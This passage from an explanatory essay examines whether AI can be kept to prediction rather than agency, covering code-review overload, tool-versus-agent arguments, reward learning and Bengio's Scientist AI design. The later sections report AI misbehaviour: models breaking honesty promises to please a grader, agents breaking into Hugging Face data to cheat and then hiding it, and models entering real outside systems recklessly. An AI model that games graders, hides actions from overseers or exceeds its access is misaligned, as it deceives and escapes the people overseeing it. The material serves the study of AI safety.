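A user asked for the opposite of what the model's designers had intended. The system had acquired no goal of its own, and its outputs still went only to people. Such misuse would be hard to prevent by changing the model, because it must recognise toxic molecules to help drug designers avoid them. Protection has to come from controls on who can use or alter the model, and from the difficulty of turning a prediction into a substance. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) raises similar concerns about models trained on biological data. It warns that they increasingly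 replace trial-and-error laboratory work with predictions, which would reduce that difficulty.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

How well people can review an answer depends heavily on what else they can compare it with.

| Output | Check that does not rely on the predictor | What the check can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mammogram score | Another reading, then a biopsy | Cancers in women whom nobody recalls |
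| Protein structure | Laboratory measurement | Errors in predictions that nobody tests |
| Drug candidate | Laboratory tests and a clinical trial | Rare or slow side effects |
| Mathematical proof | A proof-checking program | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| Computer code | Reading it and running tests | Faults that the tests do not trigger |

Outputs can be checked most dependably in mathematics. In 2026 Anthropic published the first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem checked by a computer program, Lean. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that proofs written for people skip obvious steps and build on centuries of published work, while Lean requires every step. People had expected translating the proof into Lean to take years, but dozens of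 AI agents working under one researcher finished it in 11 days.

Lean applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, and a persuasive explanation doesn't affect the result. People therefore don't have to trust the agents or read all of their work, but they do have to trust Lean and confirm that the statement it checked is really Fermat's theorem. The theorem takes one line to state, so confirming this is manageable. It would be much harder to write, and then check, a formal statement that a large piece of software will never harm its users.

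Medical diagnosis from a written case is near the other extreme. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Sánchez suggests that screening software helps because a doctor can quickly inspect the spot it marks, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Doctors may therefore be unable to tell when a better-informed system is right. The trial did not test this explanation, but if it is correct, review will be least useful on the questions where a very capable predictor has the most to offer.

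### Code that arrives faster than people can read it

Programmers can read code and run tests on it, so code review should work fairly well if they have enough time. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company where reviewers ran short of time. In June 2025 the company's technical head told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The coding tools included agents and were not pure predictors, but the people reviewing their code had the same task that the proposal gives its reviewers.

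Changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when AI wrote about 90 percent of them. The company's total volume of changes grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of changes | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
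| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated system | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful reading, and the extra reviews were either quick approvals or done by machines. But reviewers still scrutinized AI's work. After the order to double output, changes written by AI drew about 9 percent more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

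He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and the automated reviewers may well have caught many faults. But reversals are a crude measure that can miss security holes, failures in use and code that nobody understands well enough to maintain.

The effect of falling coverage is easy to calculate. If a system produces *N* answers, a share *h* of them harmful, and people read a share *c* and catch a share *r* of the harmful ones they read, the number that get through is

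$$N\,h\,(1-c\,r)$$

Suppose reviewers catch 80 percent of the harmful changes they read, and the share of changes that are harmful stays the same. When coverage falls from 89 to 68 percent and volume grows 3.1 times, the number of harmful changes that get past people rises almost fivefold. The 80 percent figure is invented, and hurried reviewers would probably catch less, which would make the increase larger. Slowing production to match the reviewers would avoid this, but the company would lose much of the speed for which it adopted AI. The desire for that speed also creates the pressure to remove the reviewer.

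### When the review premise holds

Taken together, the evidence supports the review premise under these conditions:

- Reviewers have evidence that doesn't come from the predictor, such as a biopsy, a measurement or their own reading of the image before they see the suggestion.
- The check covers the harm in question. A test of whether a molecule works may say nothing about its side effects.
- Checking is much easier than finding the answer, and there are enough skilled reviewers for the number of answers.
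- A mistake that gets through does limited damage, and somebody regularly compares large numbers of answers with what happened.
- The people who decide what to do with an answer want to avoid the harm.

These conditions are weaker than the human validator assumption in Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' second theorem, which assumes that a reviewer never overlooks a harmful sequence. Breast screening meets most of the conditions, although cancers that both the software and the radiologist miss may stay hidden until symptoms appear. A long plan for reforming an economy would fail several, since reviewers would have little to judge it by besides the persuasive arguments in the plan itself.

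People could ask only questions that meet the conditions, as Bostrom suggested for untrusted oracles. Sometimes they can turn a difficult question into a suitable one, for example by asking for a proof instead of an opinion. But a check as strong as Lean's makes the restriction to prediction less important, since it worked on a proof that agents had written. The restriction matters most for answers that people can't check well, and for those answers its safety depends on the goal premise.

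## How text predictors became agents

The restraint premise requires developers and users to keep a system restricted to prediction, but they did not do so with language models. Companies turned their text predictors into agents that send email, write software and spend money, without having to start again with a different kind of model.

### A loop, tools and rewards

Suppose a customer hasn't paid a small firm's invoice. A pure text predictor can continue a letter that begins "Dear Ms Hall, our records show", and the owner reads the result and decides whether to post it. Developers can turn the same predictor into an agent that collects debts by adding a loop, then tools, then rewards.

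The loop is a short program that puts each output back into the model's next input. The model writes a plan for recovering the money, then a letter based on the plan, then a list of the letter's faults. The "master" program that Tallinn described to Karnofsky in 2011 also worked by repeated questions. The owner now sees only the last output in a long chain, so the review premise fails for all the earlier ones.

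To add tools, developers program the software running the model to detect set commands in its text, such as one that sends an email or checks a bank balance. The software executes each command and adds the result to the model's input. The channel premise then no longer holds, because the text has effects before anyone reads it. The model's parameters need not change. The model may still be predicting what comes next in a record of somebody trying to collect a debt, with no goals beyond those of the character it imitates.

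Reinforcement learning on completed tasks changes the model's parameters. If the reward comes when the customer pays, training reinforces whatever gets invoices paid, which could include threats and invented legal deadlines. Because training now selects outputs for their effects, the training premise fails, and so does the main reason for believing the goal premise.

In September 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described how developers train their most advanced models in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* They first train the model to imitate human text, then use reinforcement learning to make it reason its way to checkable answers, complete tasks with software and people, and behave in ways that human raters approve of. Bengio writes that after training ends, the system continues to behave as if it were still receiving rewards.

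These kinds of training depart from prediction to different degrees. A model rewarded for correctly answering a fixed arithmetic problem can't gain anything by changing the outside world. But it learns to choose early words that help it reach the right answer later, so it is no longer myopic. A model rewarded for approval can gain by influencing its reader, and Bengio notes that flattery often scores better than the truth.

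### The cost of waiting for a person

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect tools to lose to agents, one economic and one about ability. The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process can gain when only part of it gets faster. If human review takes a share *h* of the total time, and everything else becomes *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

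$$S=\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/k}\ \le\ \frac{1}{h}$$

If review takes half the time, *S* cannot exceed 2, however fast the machine becomes. Branwen gives the example of a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. This limit does not apply to a rival without an overseer.

Removing the reviewer also saves a larger share of the time as the system gets faster. If the system takes nine hours to prepare an analysis and a person takes one hour to check it, dropping the check saves a tenth of the total time. Once the system needs nine minutes, dropping the check cuts the total from 69 minutes to nine.

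Amdahl's law is about the delay on a single decision. Hiring more reviewers lets a firm handle more decisions at once, but it doesn't speed up any one of them. The argument is therefore strongest in trading and warfare, where a few seconds matter. It is much weaker for cases like the drug classifier, because a clinical trial takes years no matter who reads the scores.

Branwen adds that reviewers contribute less as the machine improves, and may end up doing harm. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mostly picked among moves the program suggested. From about 2007, by Branwen's account, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Chess is unusually well suited to removing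 people, because the players only want to win and the program can measure that.

Customer demand also favors agents. Karnofsky took Google Maps as his model for general AI, but Branwen points out that drivers would rather be driven to their destination than get good advice about routes. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change but expects the pressure to continue. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, pressure for more output reduced human review without anyone deciding to abolish it.

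### How acting can improve prediction

Branwen's more ambitious argument, about ability, is that agents will be better even at prediction, because a system that can choose what to look at, how long to think and which experiment to run will learn more than one that takes whatever data it gets.

Suppose a system has to find the temperature at which a new material melts, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. Each test shows whether the material is solid or liquid at one temperature. If the system tests temperatures at random, it needs roughly a thousand tests to locate the melting point to within a degree. If it chooses each temperature, it can start at 500, then test 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Ten tests are enough, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. Branwen cites a theoretical result in which choosing the examples reduces the number needed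 for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

Random data would hardly help with some problems. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never pick anything up, so a record of its movements contains almost no successes to learn from. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in a database of human games, which brought it to the level of a professional player. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which led it to positions that had never come up in the human games.

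Branwen extends the idea to choices inside the computer, such as which part of an input to attend to, how many steps to use on a question, which examples to train on and how to design the network. These are "actions" only in a loose sense. A language model's attention mechanism is learned through ordinary next-token prediction, and it gives the model no more incentive to affect the world than the drug classifier has. A predictor can use many of these methods and still satisfy the goal premise.

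Choices about experiments are harder to keep inside the computer, but people could make them. The system could display 750 degrees as the most informative temperature to test next, and a technician could decide whether to heat the furnace, much as Karnofsky proposed for a tool that needs more data. The tool would then learn from the same ten tests as the agent and lose only the time the technician takes. Much of the ability argument therefore depends on speed. The delay matters little for slow experiments, but AlphaGo had to play enormous numbers of games, and its training would have been impossible if a person had to approve each move.

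Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good. An agent can choose to take no action except answering questions, in which case it does exactly what a tool does. If Π<sub>tool</sub> is the set of policies open to a tool and Π<sub>agent</sub> the larger set open to an agent, then for any score *V*

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\text{agent}}}V(\pi)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\text{tool}}}V(\pi)$$

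The inequality is certain, but it compares the best possible policies, and training may not find them. Branwen therefore assumes that the agent has enough data to learn where acting doesn't help and to stop acting there, and that it operates long enough for the gains from exploring to make up for the losses. The proof also has no bearing on safety unless *V* counts every harm people care about. If *V* is money recovered from debtors, the best agent will recover at least as much as the best tool, but it may do so by means the firm's owner would never have approved.

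### General ability without a general agent

The engineer Eric Drexler makes the fullest case against Branwen's conclusion in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that people value AI for the services it performs, such as translating a text, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every ability. General intelligence would then be a property of a collection of systems. The collection would be general because its services would include helping to develop any new service people wanted. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services.

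Translation is the clearest example. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but each job would still begin with one text and end with another. The job involves no later outcomes, so self-preservation or extra resources would not help a system do it well. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis supports Drexler's argument because it allows a highly intelligent system to have a small, short task. Drexler also expects stronger optimisation to narrow a system's attention to its task, since training will tend to remove time spent on anything else.

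Drexler describes an engineering design service to show that the approach could handle open-ended work. One component talks with the client, and another turns the conversation into a technical specification. Others generate candidate designs, simulate them and score the results against the specification. The client then sees the best designs and asks for changes. No component's task is to improve itself or to make the world match a utility function. The time spent on human oversight is useful, because finding out what the client wants is part of the design work.

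Drexler answers the economic argument by noting that people can delay a process by taking part in it, but can set its objectives and monitor it from outside. Basic AI research could run at machine speed under monitoring, because a better training algorithm has no direct effect on the world until somebody builds an application with it. Drexler concedes that machines will take over missile guidance and financial trading. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and allow more time, and a system good enough to make excellent decisions could instead suggest excellent options. Leaders would therefore have little reason to give up their authority.

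Advice brings back the problem of an oracle that steers its readers. Suppose following a plan would be worth 100 to a client, ignoring it would be worth nothing, and the client has an even chance of following it. An adviser scored on what finally happens expects 50, and can raise this to 90 by exaggerating until the client is 90 percent likely to agree. Drexler would score the adviser on the value of the plan given that the client follows it:

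$$\mathbb{E}[\,U\mid \text{the client follows the plan}\,]$$

This is 100 whether or not the adviser exaggerates, so exaggeration brings no benefit. But Drexler warns that competition could undo the safeguard, because if developers succeed by selling the most popular advice, they will tend to build advisers that charm their clients.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, a sympathetic account of Drexler's report, raises three doubts. Some problems, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from and seem to need broad common sense. Training systems in simulated worlds might produce agents more easily than services. And intelligence may depend on actively choosing what to investigate, which is close to Branwen's argument about ability. Drexler replies to the first doubt that a system with general knowledge can still provide a bounded service. The review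 also questions whether people will settle for services if agents are more effective. Drexler rejects the premise that agents are more effective, arguing that the service of developing new services could supply anything a self-improving agent could offer, with less risk.

However, Drexler does not argue for restricting AI to prediction. His collection of services includes stable agents with limited tasks, and he does not object to reinforcement learning. He also admits that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that coupled services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and that advanced services would make dangerous agents easier to build. Drexler thinks that nobody needs such agents, but that someone will probably build one unless people actively prevent it.

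### Agents and answers in late 2026

Agents are now ordinary consumer products. In December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, and can do so without being prompted. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for the company's agent, Muse, within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

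Branwen predicted this, and it is strong evidence against the restraint premise, because millions of people connected an agent to their accounts even though the same companies offered tools. It is weaker evidence for Branwen's exact reasoning, because people who let an agent do their shopping are probably avoiding a chore rather than trying to beat a competitor.

Mathematics offers better support for the argument about ability. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Dozens of Anthropic's agents produced the checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In both projects, people set the goals and a computer could check the final proof, so the projects also look rather like Drexler's bounded services.

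Systems that only answer questions also seem to be very useful when the questions are well defined. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got the right final answer on 49 of them, at an average cost of less than $3 each. But if developers trained this model as Bengio describes, part of its skill comes from reinforcement learning. The result therefore supports limiting what people let a model do, but it doesn't show that training on prediction alone would have produced the same ability.

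Drexler's forecast has been less accurate about the form AI would take. He expected specialised components, but a single general model now writes code, drafts letters and solves physics problems. The agents on sale are still products that people direct at tasks. Their popularity doesn't refute the claim that self-modifying systems with open-ended aims have little to offer, because these agents are not systems of that kind.

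### Siding with the grader

When a model learns from rewards, an automatic process called a grader scores its attempts. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or to do whatever the grader rewards. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

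The researchers took OpenAI's o3 model at several stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. At each stage, they made two copies and trained them to predict thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other's described a grader that rewarded honesty and a leadership that wanted the task finished. None of the documents described how a model behaves, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. Both copies were then given a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest with a supervisor.

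| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Much of the later model's honesty therefore seems to have depended on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Over 14 sets of tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers. Comparisons that left out the grader changed much less, which suggests that training had made the model more sensitive to graders in particular and not just to any instruction. In a separate test of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, the average shift in the grader's favour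 was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for a version that researchers had trained to cheat on tests.

These results come mostly from programming tasks and from versions of o3 that the public never used, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They also can't rule out that something else in the invented documents influenced the copies. Within those limits, the experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can, contrary to the goal premise, produce a system that picks its outputs by the results it expects from them. The experiments also weaken Drexler's hope that optimisation keeps a system focused on its task, because when one model trains on a great many tasks, working out what the grader rewards helps with all of them.

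In 2026 developers disclosed several cases of agents acting on real systems without permission. In July, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into private data at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on their tasks, and then tried to hide it (Santos Paulo, *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom*, 2026). OpenAI later announced further incidents and wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Slashdot, *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively*, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which its Claude models entered real outside systems. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly, discounting evidence that the systems were real.

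### Staying close to the predictor

Developers have a standard way to keep a rewarded model from drifting too far. They start with the text predictor, which they call the base model, and subtract a penalty from the reward as the new model's behaviour moves away from the base model's. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}\right]$$

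Here π(*a*) is the probability that the new model produces a sequence of actions *a*, and β(*a*) is the base model's probability for the same sequence. If the base model would produce a sequence once in 1,000 times and the new model always produces it, the distance is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Researchers hope that a model close to a predictor of people will keep acting much as people do. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this hope is unreliable when the base model is only a prediction of people's behaviour.

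One problem is that a model can be close to the predictor but far from the people being predicted. Suppose office staff never delete a client's files without asking. A predictor trained on too few cases to rule this out might give it a probability of one in 200. A new model that deletes files without asking once in 200 times is at zero distance from the predictor but infinite distance from the staff.

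The main theorem is about an ideal predictor, which considers every program that could have produced its data and gives shorter programs more weight. One such program describes people behaving as they always have until some event that has never happened before, and from then on doing whatever gets the most reward. Until the event occurs, this program fits the data exactly as well as the ordinary one, so it gets less weight only because it is longer. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, it gets about a millionth of the ordinary program's weight. A model that switches to maximising reward after the event therefore incurs a one-time penalty of about 14 (the natural logarithm of a million), however long it continues.

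More data barely helps, because the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows more complex extremely slowly as the record gets longer, as Cohen and colleagues prove. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions missing from enormous data sets.

Because nobody can build the ideal predictor, an experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral wrote a student's half of a conversation, and a second model wrote the teacher's half. The second model was trained by reinforcement learning, with more reward when the student's replies sounded positive and a penalty for departing from Mixtral's predictions. It learned to say nothing, because silence tended to produce an empty reply, which the scoring program rated as neutral and gave half the maximum reward. Most of the penalty came from the first few silences.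 After that, Mixtral itself predicted that the silence would continue, so staying silent added almost no penalty.

The limit on the total distance was 10 in some runs and 20 in others. A limit of 10 allows behaviour that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers responds to students with repeated silence. Another language model compared transcripts and chose the unmodified Mixtral's teaching over that of the version limited to 10 in 85 percent of comparisons, and over that of the version limited to 20 in 89 percent.

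The experiment shows that a penalty over a whole conversation can fail to preserve the character of the base model, though a silent teacher is not a catastrophe and the experiment doesn't test the theorem's claim that the most rewarding behaviour will usually be simple to describe. This finding matters for the prediction proposal because a developer might otherwise argue that an agent inherits the safety of the predictor it came from. Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the base model with an imitator that assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible explanation of the data, and requests human help when the explanations conflict. The imitator would have strong guarantees, but nobody yet knows a practical way to compute it.

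### Keeping the restriction by rule

If people don't choose to keep AI restricted, governments or agreements between developers might require it. Several groups campaigned for similar restrictions in 2025 and 2026. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes preventing uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence while people continue to build many other kinds of AI as human tools. The Foresight Institute's Tool AI Pathway scenario explores how far advanced tools with limited agency could supply the benefits people expect from AGI.

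The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, has been the most active. In the institute's May 2026 podcast *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, argued for tools built for particular purposes and kept under meaningful human control. He would support them with legal liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), drawn up in New Orleans in January, opposes a "race to replace" people in their work and decisions. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced spending of up to $8 million on AI safety rules in general, not on tool AI specifically. By September, millions of people had backed a demand for human control of AI, according to Scripps News' *Millions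 back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026).

These campaigns ask for less than the restraint premise requires. A system under human control can still book flights or run laboratory equipment, and a purpose-built tool may have learned from rewards. The campaigns could therefore succeed completely while most of the five premises remained false.

Liability works directly on the economic argument, by making it more expensive to drop the reviewer. Suppose review costs *c* for each output, a share *p* of outputs is harmful, reviewers catch a share *r* of those, and each harmful output that gets through costs the firm *L*. Review pays for itself when

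$$r\,p\,L>c$$

If a check costs £5, one output in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers catch half of the harmful ones, a firm will keep its reviewers only if each harm costs it more than £10,000. A court can make the firm pay that much for a wrongly cancelled pension. But a firm can't pay out more than it owns, so liability is weakest for the catastrophes that the proposal is meant to prevent.

A direct ban would be easier to enforce on large-scale reinforcement learning than on writing the loop and connecting the tools. Anyone who can run a capable predictor can do the latter, so a ban would have to cover every user. Far fewer organisations do large-scale reinforcement learning, and inspectors could check whether a company rewards its models for completing tasks. Banning that would restore the training premise for new models, but existing agents would remain in circulation. It would also put any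 country that obeyed it at a disadvantage to rivals that did not, so it would need the sort of international agreement Aguirre calls for.

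## Scientist AI: a predictor trained to have no stake in outcomes

Scientist AI is Yoshua Bengio's alternative to agents that learn from rewards, and it is a predictor whose training never depends on the effects of its answers. It is the most fully developed current proposal for restricting AI to prediction. Bengio and others at LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal, have tried to specify what such a predictor would learn from, what its training would have to exclude, and why it would be unlikely to be dangerous.

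### From an essay to a formal argument

In *AI Scientists* (2023), Bengio described a system modelled on a theoretical physicist who reads everything and never runs an experiment. One network would propose theories that fit the available data, and a second would learn from those theories to answer questions. Bengio thought the first network was the safest kind of AI because it would have no goals and make no plans. He called the second an "AI Agent" because people could use its answers to direct actions.

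The system would consider several theories rather than commit to one. Suppose a factory wants to discharge a chemical into a river. One theory, with a probability of 90 percent, implies that the chemical is harmless. Another, with a probability of 10 percent, implies an even chance that it kills the fish. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would report no risk, whereas weighting both theories by their probabilities gives a risk of 5 percent. Bengio argued that current training methods can leave a network implicitly relying on a single theory. A system that averaged over theories could reject any action whose probability of major harm exceeded a small threshold chosen by people. The proposal therefore included using the predictor to check other AI systems from the start.

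Bengio, Cohen and colleagues turned the essay into a research plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They divide agency into intelligence, goals and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. They argue that people could lose control of a system only if it has all three, so removing any one should avert most of that risk. LawZero describes Scientist AI as designed for intelligence but with limited goals and affordances, and treats each component as a matter of degree. Since the system's answers still influence the people who read them, the case for its safety relies mainly on the absence of goals.

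Bengio, Richardson and colleagues made the formal argument in mid-2026, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. "Disinterested" means that training gives the predictor no stake in which outcomes its answers cause.

### Keeping a claim apart from its truth

A language model trains on text as people wrote it, including the flattery, threats and lies, and learns to produce similar text. Scientist AI's developers would first rewrite their sources so that every record is true. They would enter direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of executed programs as facts, and almost everything else as a record that a certain source said something at a certain time. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Flat Earth Society web page, which stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The record would be true because the page did state this, whether or not the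 claim itself is true.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, mention a company that says its product is safe. Suppose the product is a sleeping pill and people want to know whether it damages the liver. With invented numbers, the system would handle the claim like this:

1. The rewriting software records that the company stated on 3 March that the pill does not damage the liver. Blood tests from patients who took the pill go in as measurements.
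2. A trained model called the explainer proposes statements that could account for these records. It has to include the company's claim itself, "the pill does not damage the liver". It might add that the company would lose a lot of money if the pill were harmful.
3. The predictor estimates how likely the statements are to be true. Say it starts at 80 percent for the pill being safe. The company would call the pill safe with a probability of 95 percent if it were safe and 90 percent if it were not, so the announcement raises the estimate only to 81 percent. The blood test results would have a probability of 5 percent with a safe pill and 60 percent with a harmful one, which brings the estimate down to 26 percent:

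$$\frac{0.80\times 0.95\times 0.05}{0.80\times 0.95\times 0.05+0.20\times 0.90\times 0.60}\approx 0.26$$

4. A guardrail estimates whether giving the user this figure would make some specified harm more likely than saying nothing. If it would not, the user receives the answer of 26 percent.

Someone could also ask whether the company will call the pill safe again next month, and the same predictor might answer 95 percent. A text predictor that continues the company's press release in effect answers this second question, even if the user wanted an answer to the first.

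The target in step 3 is the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that results from combining a starting estimate, called the prior, with the evidence:

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,\,D_n)$$

Here $D_n$ is the rewritten data set of *n* records, $P_0$ is the prior, which favours simpler theories, *y* is the statement in question and *x* is the context. Nobody can compute this exactly for so many statements, so a neural network, *Q*, learns to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest, even if it is sometimes wrong, when its answers depend on the prior, the data and the network's limits, and not on the effects those answers will have.

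On many subjects the data would contain people's claims but hardly any direct measurements, so the network might never learn what "is true" means there. Bengio and colleagues reply that one fact can explain many claims. If a compound has some property, for example, a model that represents this fact can more compactly explain reports of it by different people in different languages. The argument is plausible for chemistry but weaker where most sources have copied the same mistake, because the copying also explains the records compactly and the predictor would have to tell the two situations apart. They treat the point as a premise that still needs testing, for instance by checking whether a predictor answers paraphrases and translations of the same question consistently.

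### What the training may not reward

The central requirement is consequence-invariant training. The procedure must contain no signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of the consequences of releasing its answers. It makes no difference whether those consequences have happened or whether someone merely predicts or wants them. This forbids:

- reinforcement learning on what happens after people receive an answer
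- penalising a predictor because its answers would lead to harm, even if the aim is to make it safer
- choosing among saved versions of the network by how accurate their forecasts proved after release
- feeding the results of released answers back into the same training run

Training may still teach the predictor to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the difference between forecasting an outcome and having a stake in it with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to forecast the World Cup. He can make his forecast accurate by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game. This would improve his score if he were scored on future matches, but not if he were scored only on matches already played.

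The rule is stricter than the condition in the 2020 theorem that learning from data is safe, which required only that the system's answers not affect its training data. It also covers selection among versions of a system, which is how the simulated news recommender came to change users' tastes. The drawback is that the rule would stop developers from choosing one version of Scientist AI over another for forecasting much better in everyday use.

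However, developers could record what happened after release and add it to the data set for a later training run. Each run would obey the rule, but a series of runs might still drift towards forecasts that come true because people believe them, as repeated retraining can in the bank-run example. Recording which forecast the system had published should help, because the next predictor could then learn the forecast's effect separately. The safety argument covers only a single run, so it doesn't show whether a series of runs would avoid this drift.

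Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the rule. When futures share the same past and are equally likely under the prior, their labels can be swapped everywhere, and training must treat a predictor and its relabelled copy in the same way. In their example, a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step, and published forecasts influence which way it goes. A predictor could steer the number to 5 by biasing its forecasts one way when the number is below 5 and the other way when it is above. A predictor that respects the symmetry between up and down can't do this, because any pull it exerts at 3 must be matched by an equal and opposite pull at −3. It could still pull the number towards zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged.

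The symmetry removes only some ways of steering. The paper requires it only of the training procedure, because a partly trained network will make lopsided errors and almost certainly break it. Outsiders would find the property hard to confirm by testing a system's answers, and exactly how it relates to the plain-language rule remains an open question.

### Publishing a forecast that people will react to

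Even a predictor trained this way will sometimes have to forecast events that depend on the forecast. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking it about an imagined world in which Scientist AI does not exist or has no influence, much as a counterfactual oracle forecasts a world where nobody reads its answer. The 2026 design can also forecast the real world. It treats publication as an event with effects of its own, so the predictor can estimate what would happen if the system published a given figure *q*. The program around the predictor, called the scaffold, looks for a figure that stays correct once it is public:

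$$q=Q\big(y\mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\text{publish } q)\big)$$

For the bank whose depositors react to forecasts, both 5 percent and 99 percent satisfy this equation. The scaffold then has to choose between them by an explicit rule that people can audit. If the rule were to prefer the figure with the lower predicted harm, for example, the scaffold would publish 5 percent.

An explicit rule is better than leaving the choice to whatever a network happened to learn, because people can read the rule and argue about it. But whoever writes the rule becomes responsible for whether there is a bank run. When no figure satisfies the equation, the scaffold may publish the one that comes closest, which can be useless. In the Covid-19 example, where any forecast above 50 percent triggers social distancing that always works, the closest figure is 50 percent. That forecast doesn't trigger distancing, so infections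 are certain to spread and the forecast is off by 50 points.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes that the scaffold use a range of harm estimates and act on the highest. If the estimates ran from 0.1 to 3 percent and the limit were 1 percent, the scaffold would withhold the answer or refer the decision elsewhere.

### Withholding an answer

The guardrail uses the predictor to judge the predictor's own answers. The designers specify a harmful event *H*. Before releasing an answer *q*, the scaffold obtains two estimates of the probability of *H*, one with the answer released and one without, and compares their log-odds:

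$$\Delta=\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{release } q)-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{release nothing}),\qquad \operatorname{logit}p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If Δ reaches a threshold α, the user gets a symbol meaning "no prediction". In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor gives a 55 percent chance that the steps work and a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure leads to a specified harm. LawZero does not give the chance of harm without the answer, but if it were 1 percent, Δ would be about 3.7 and the scaffold would return no prediction.

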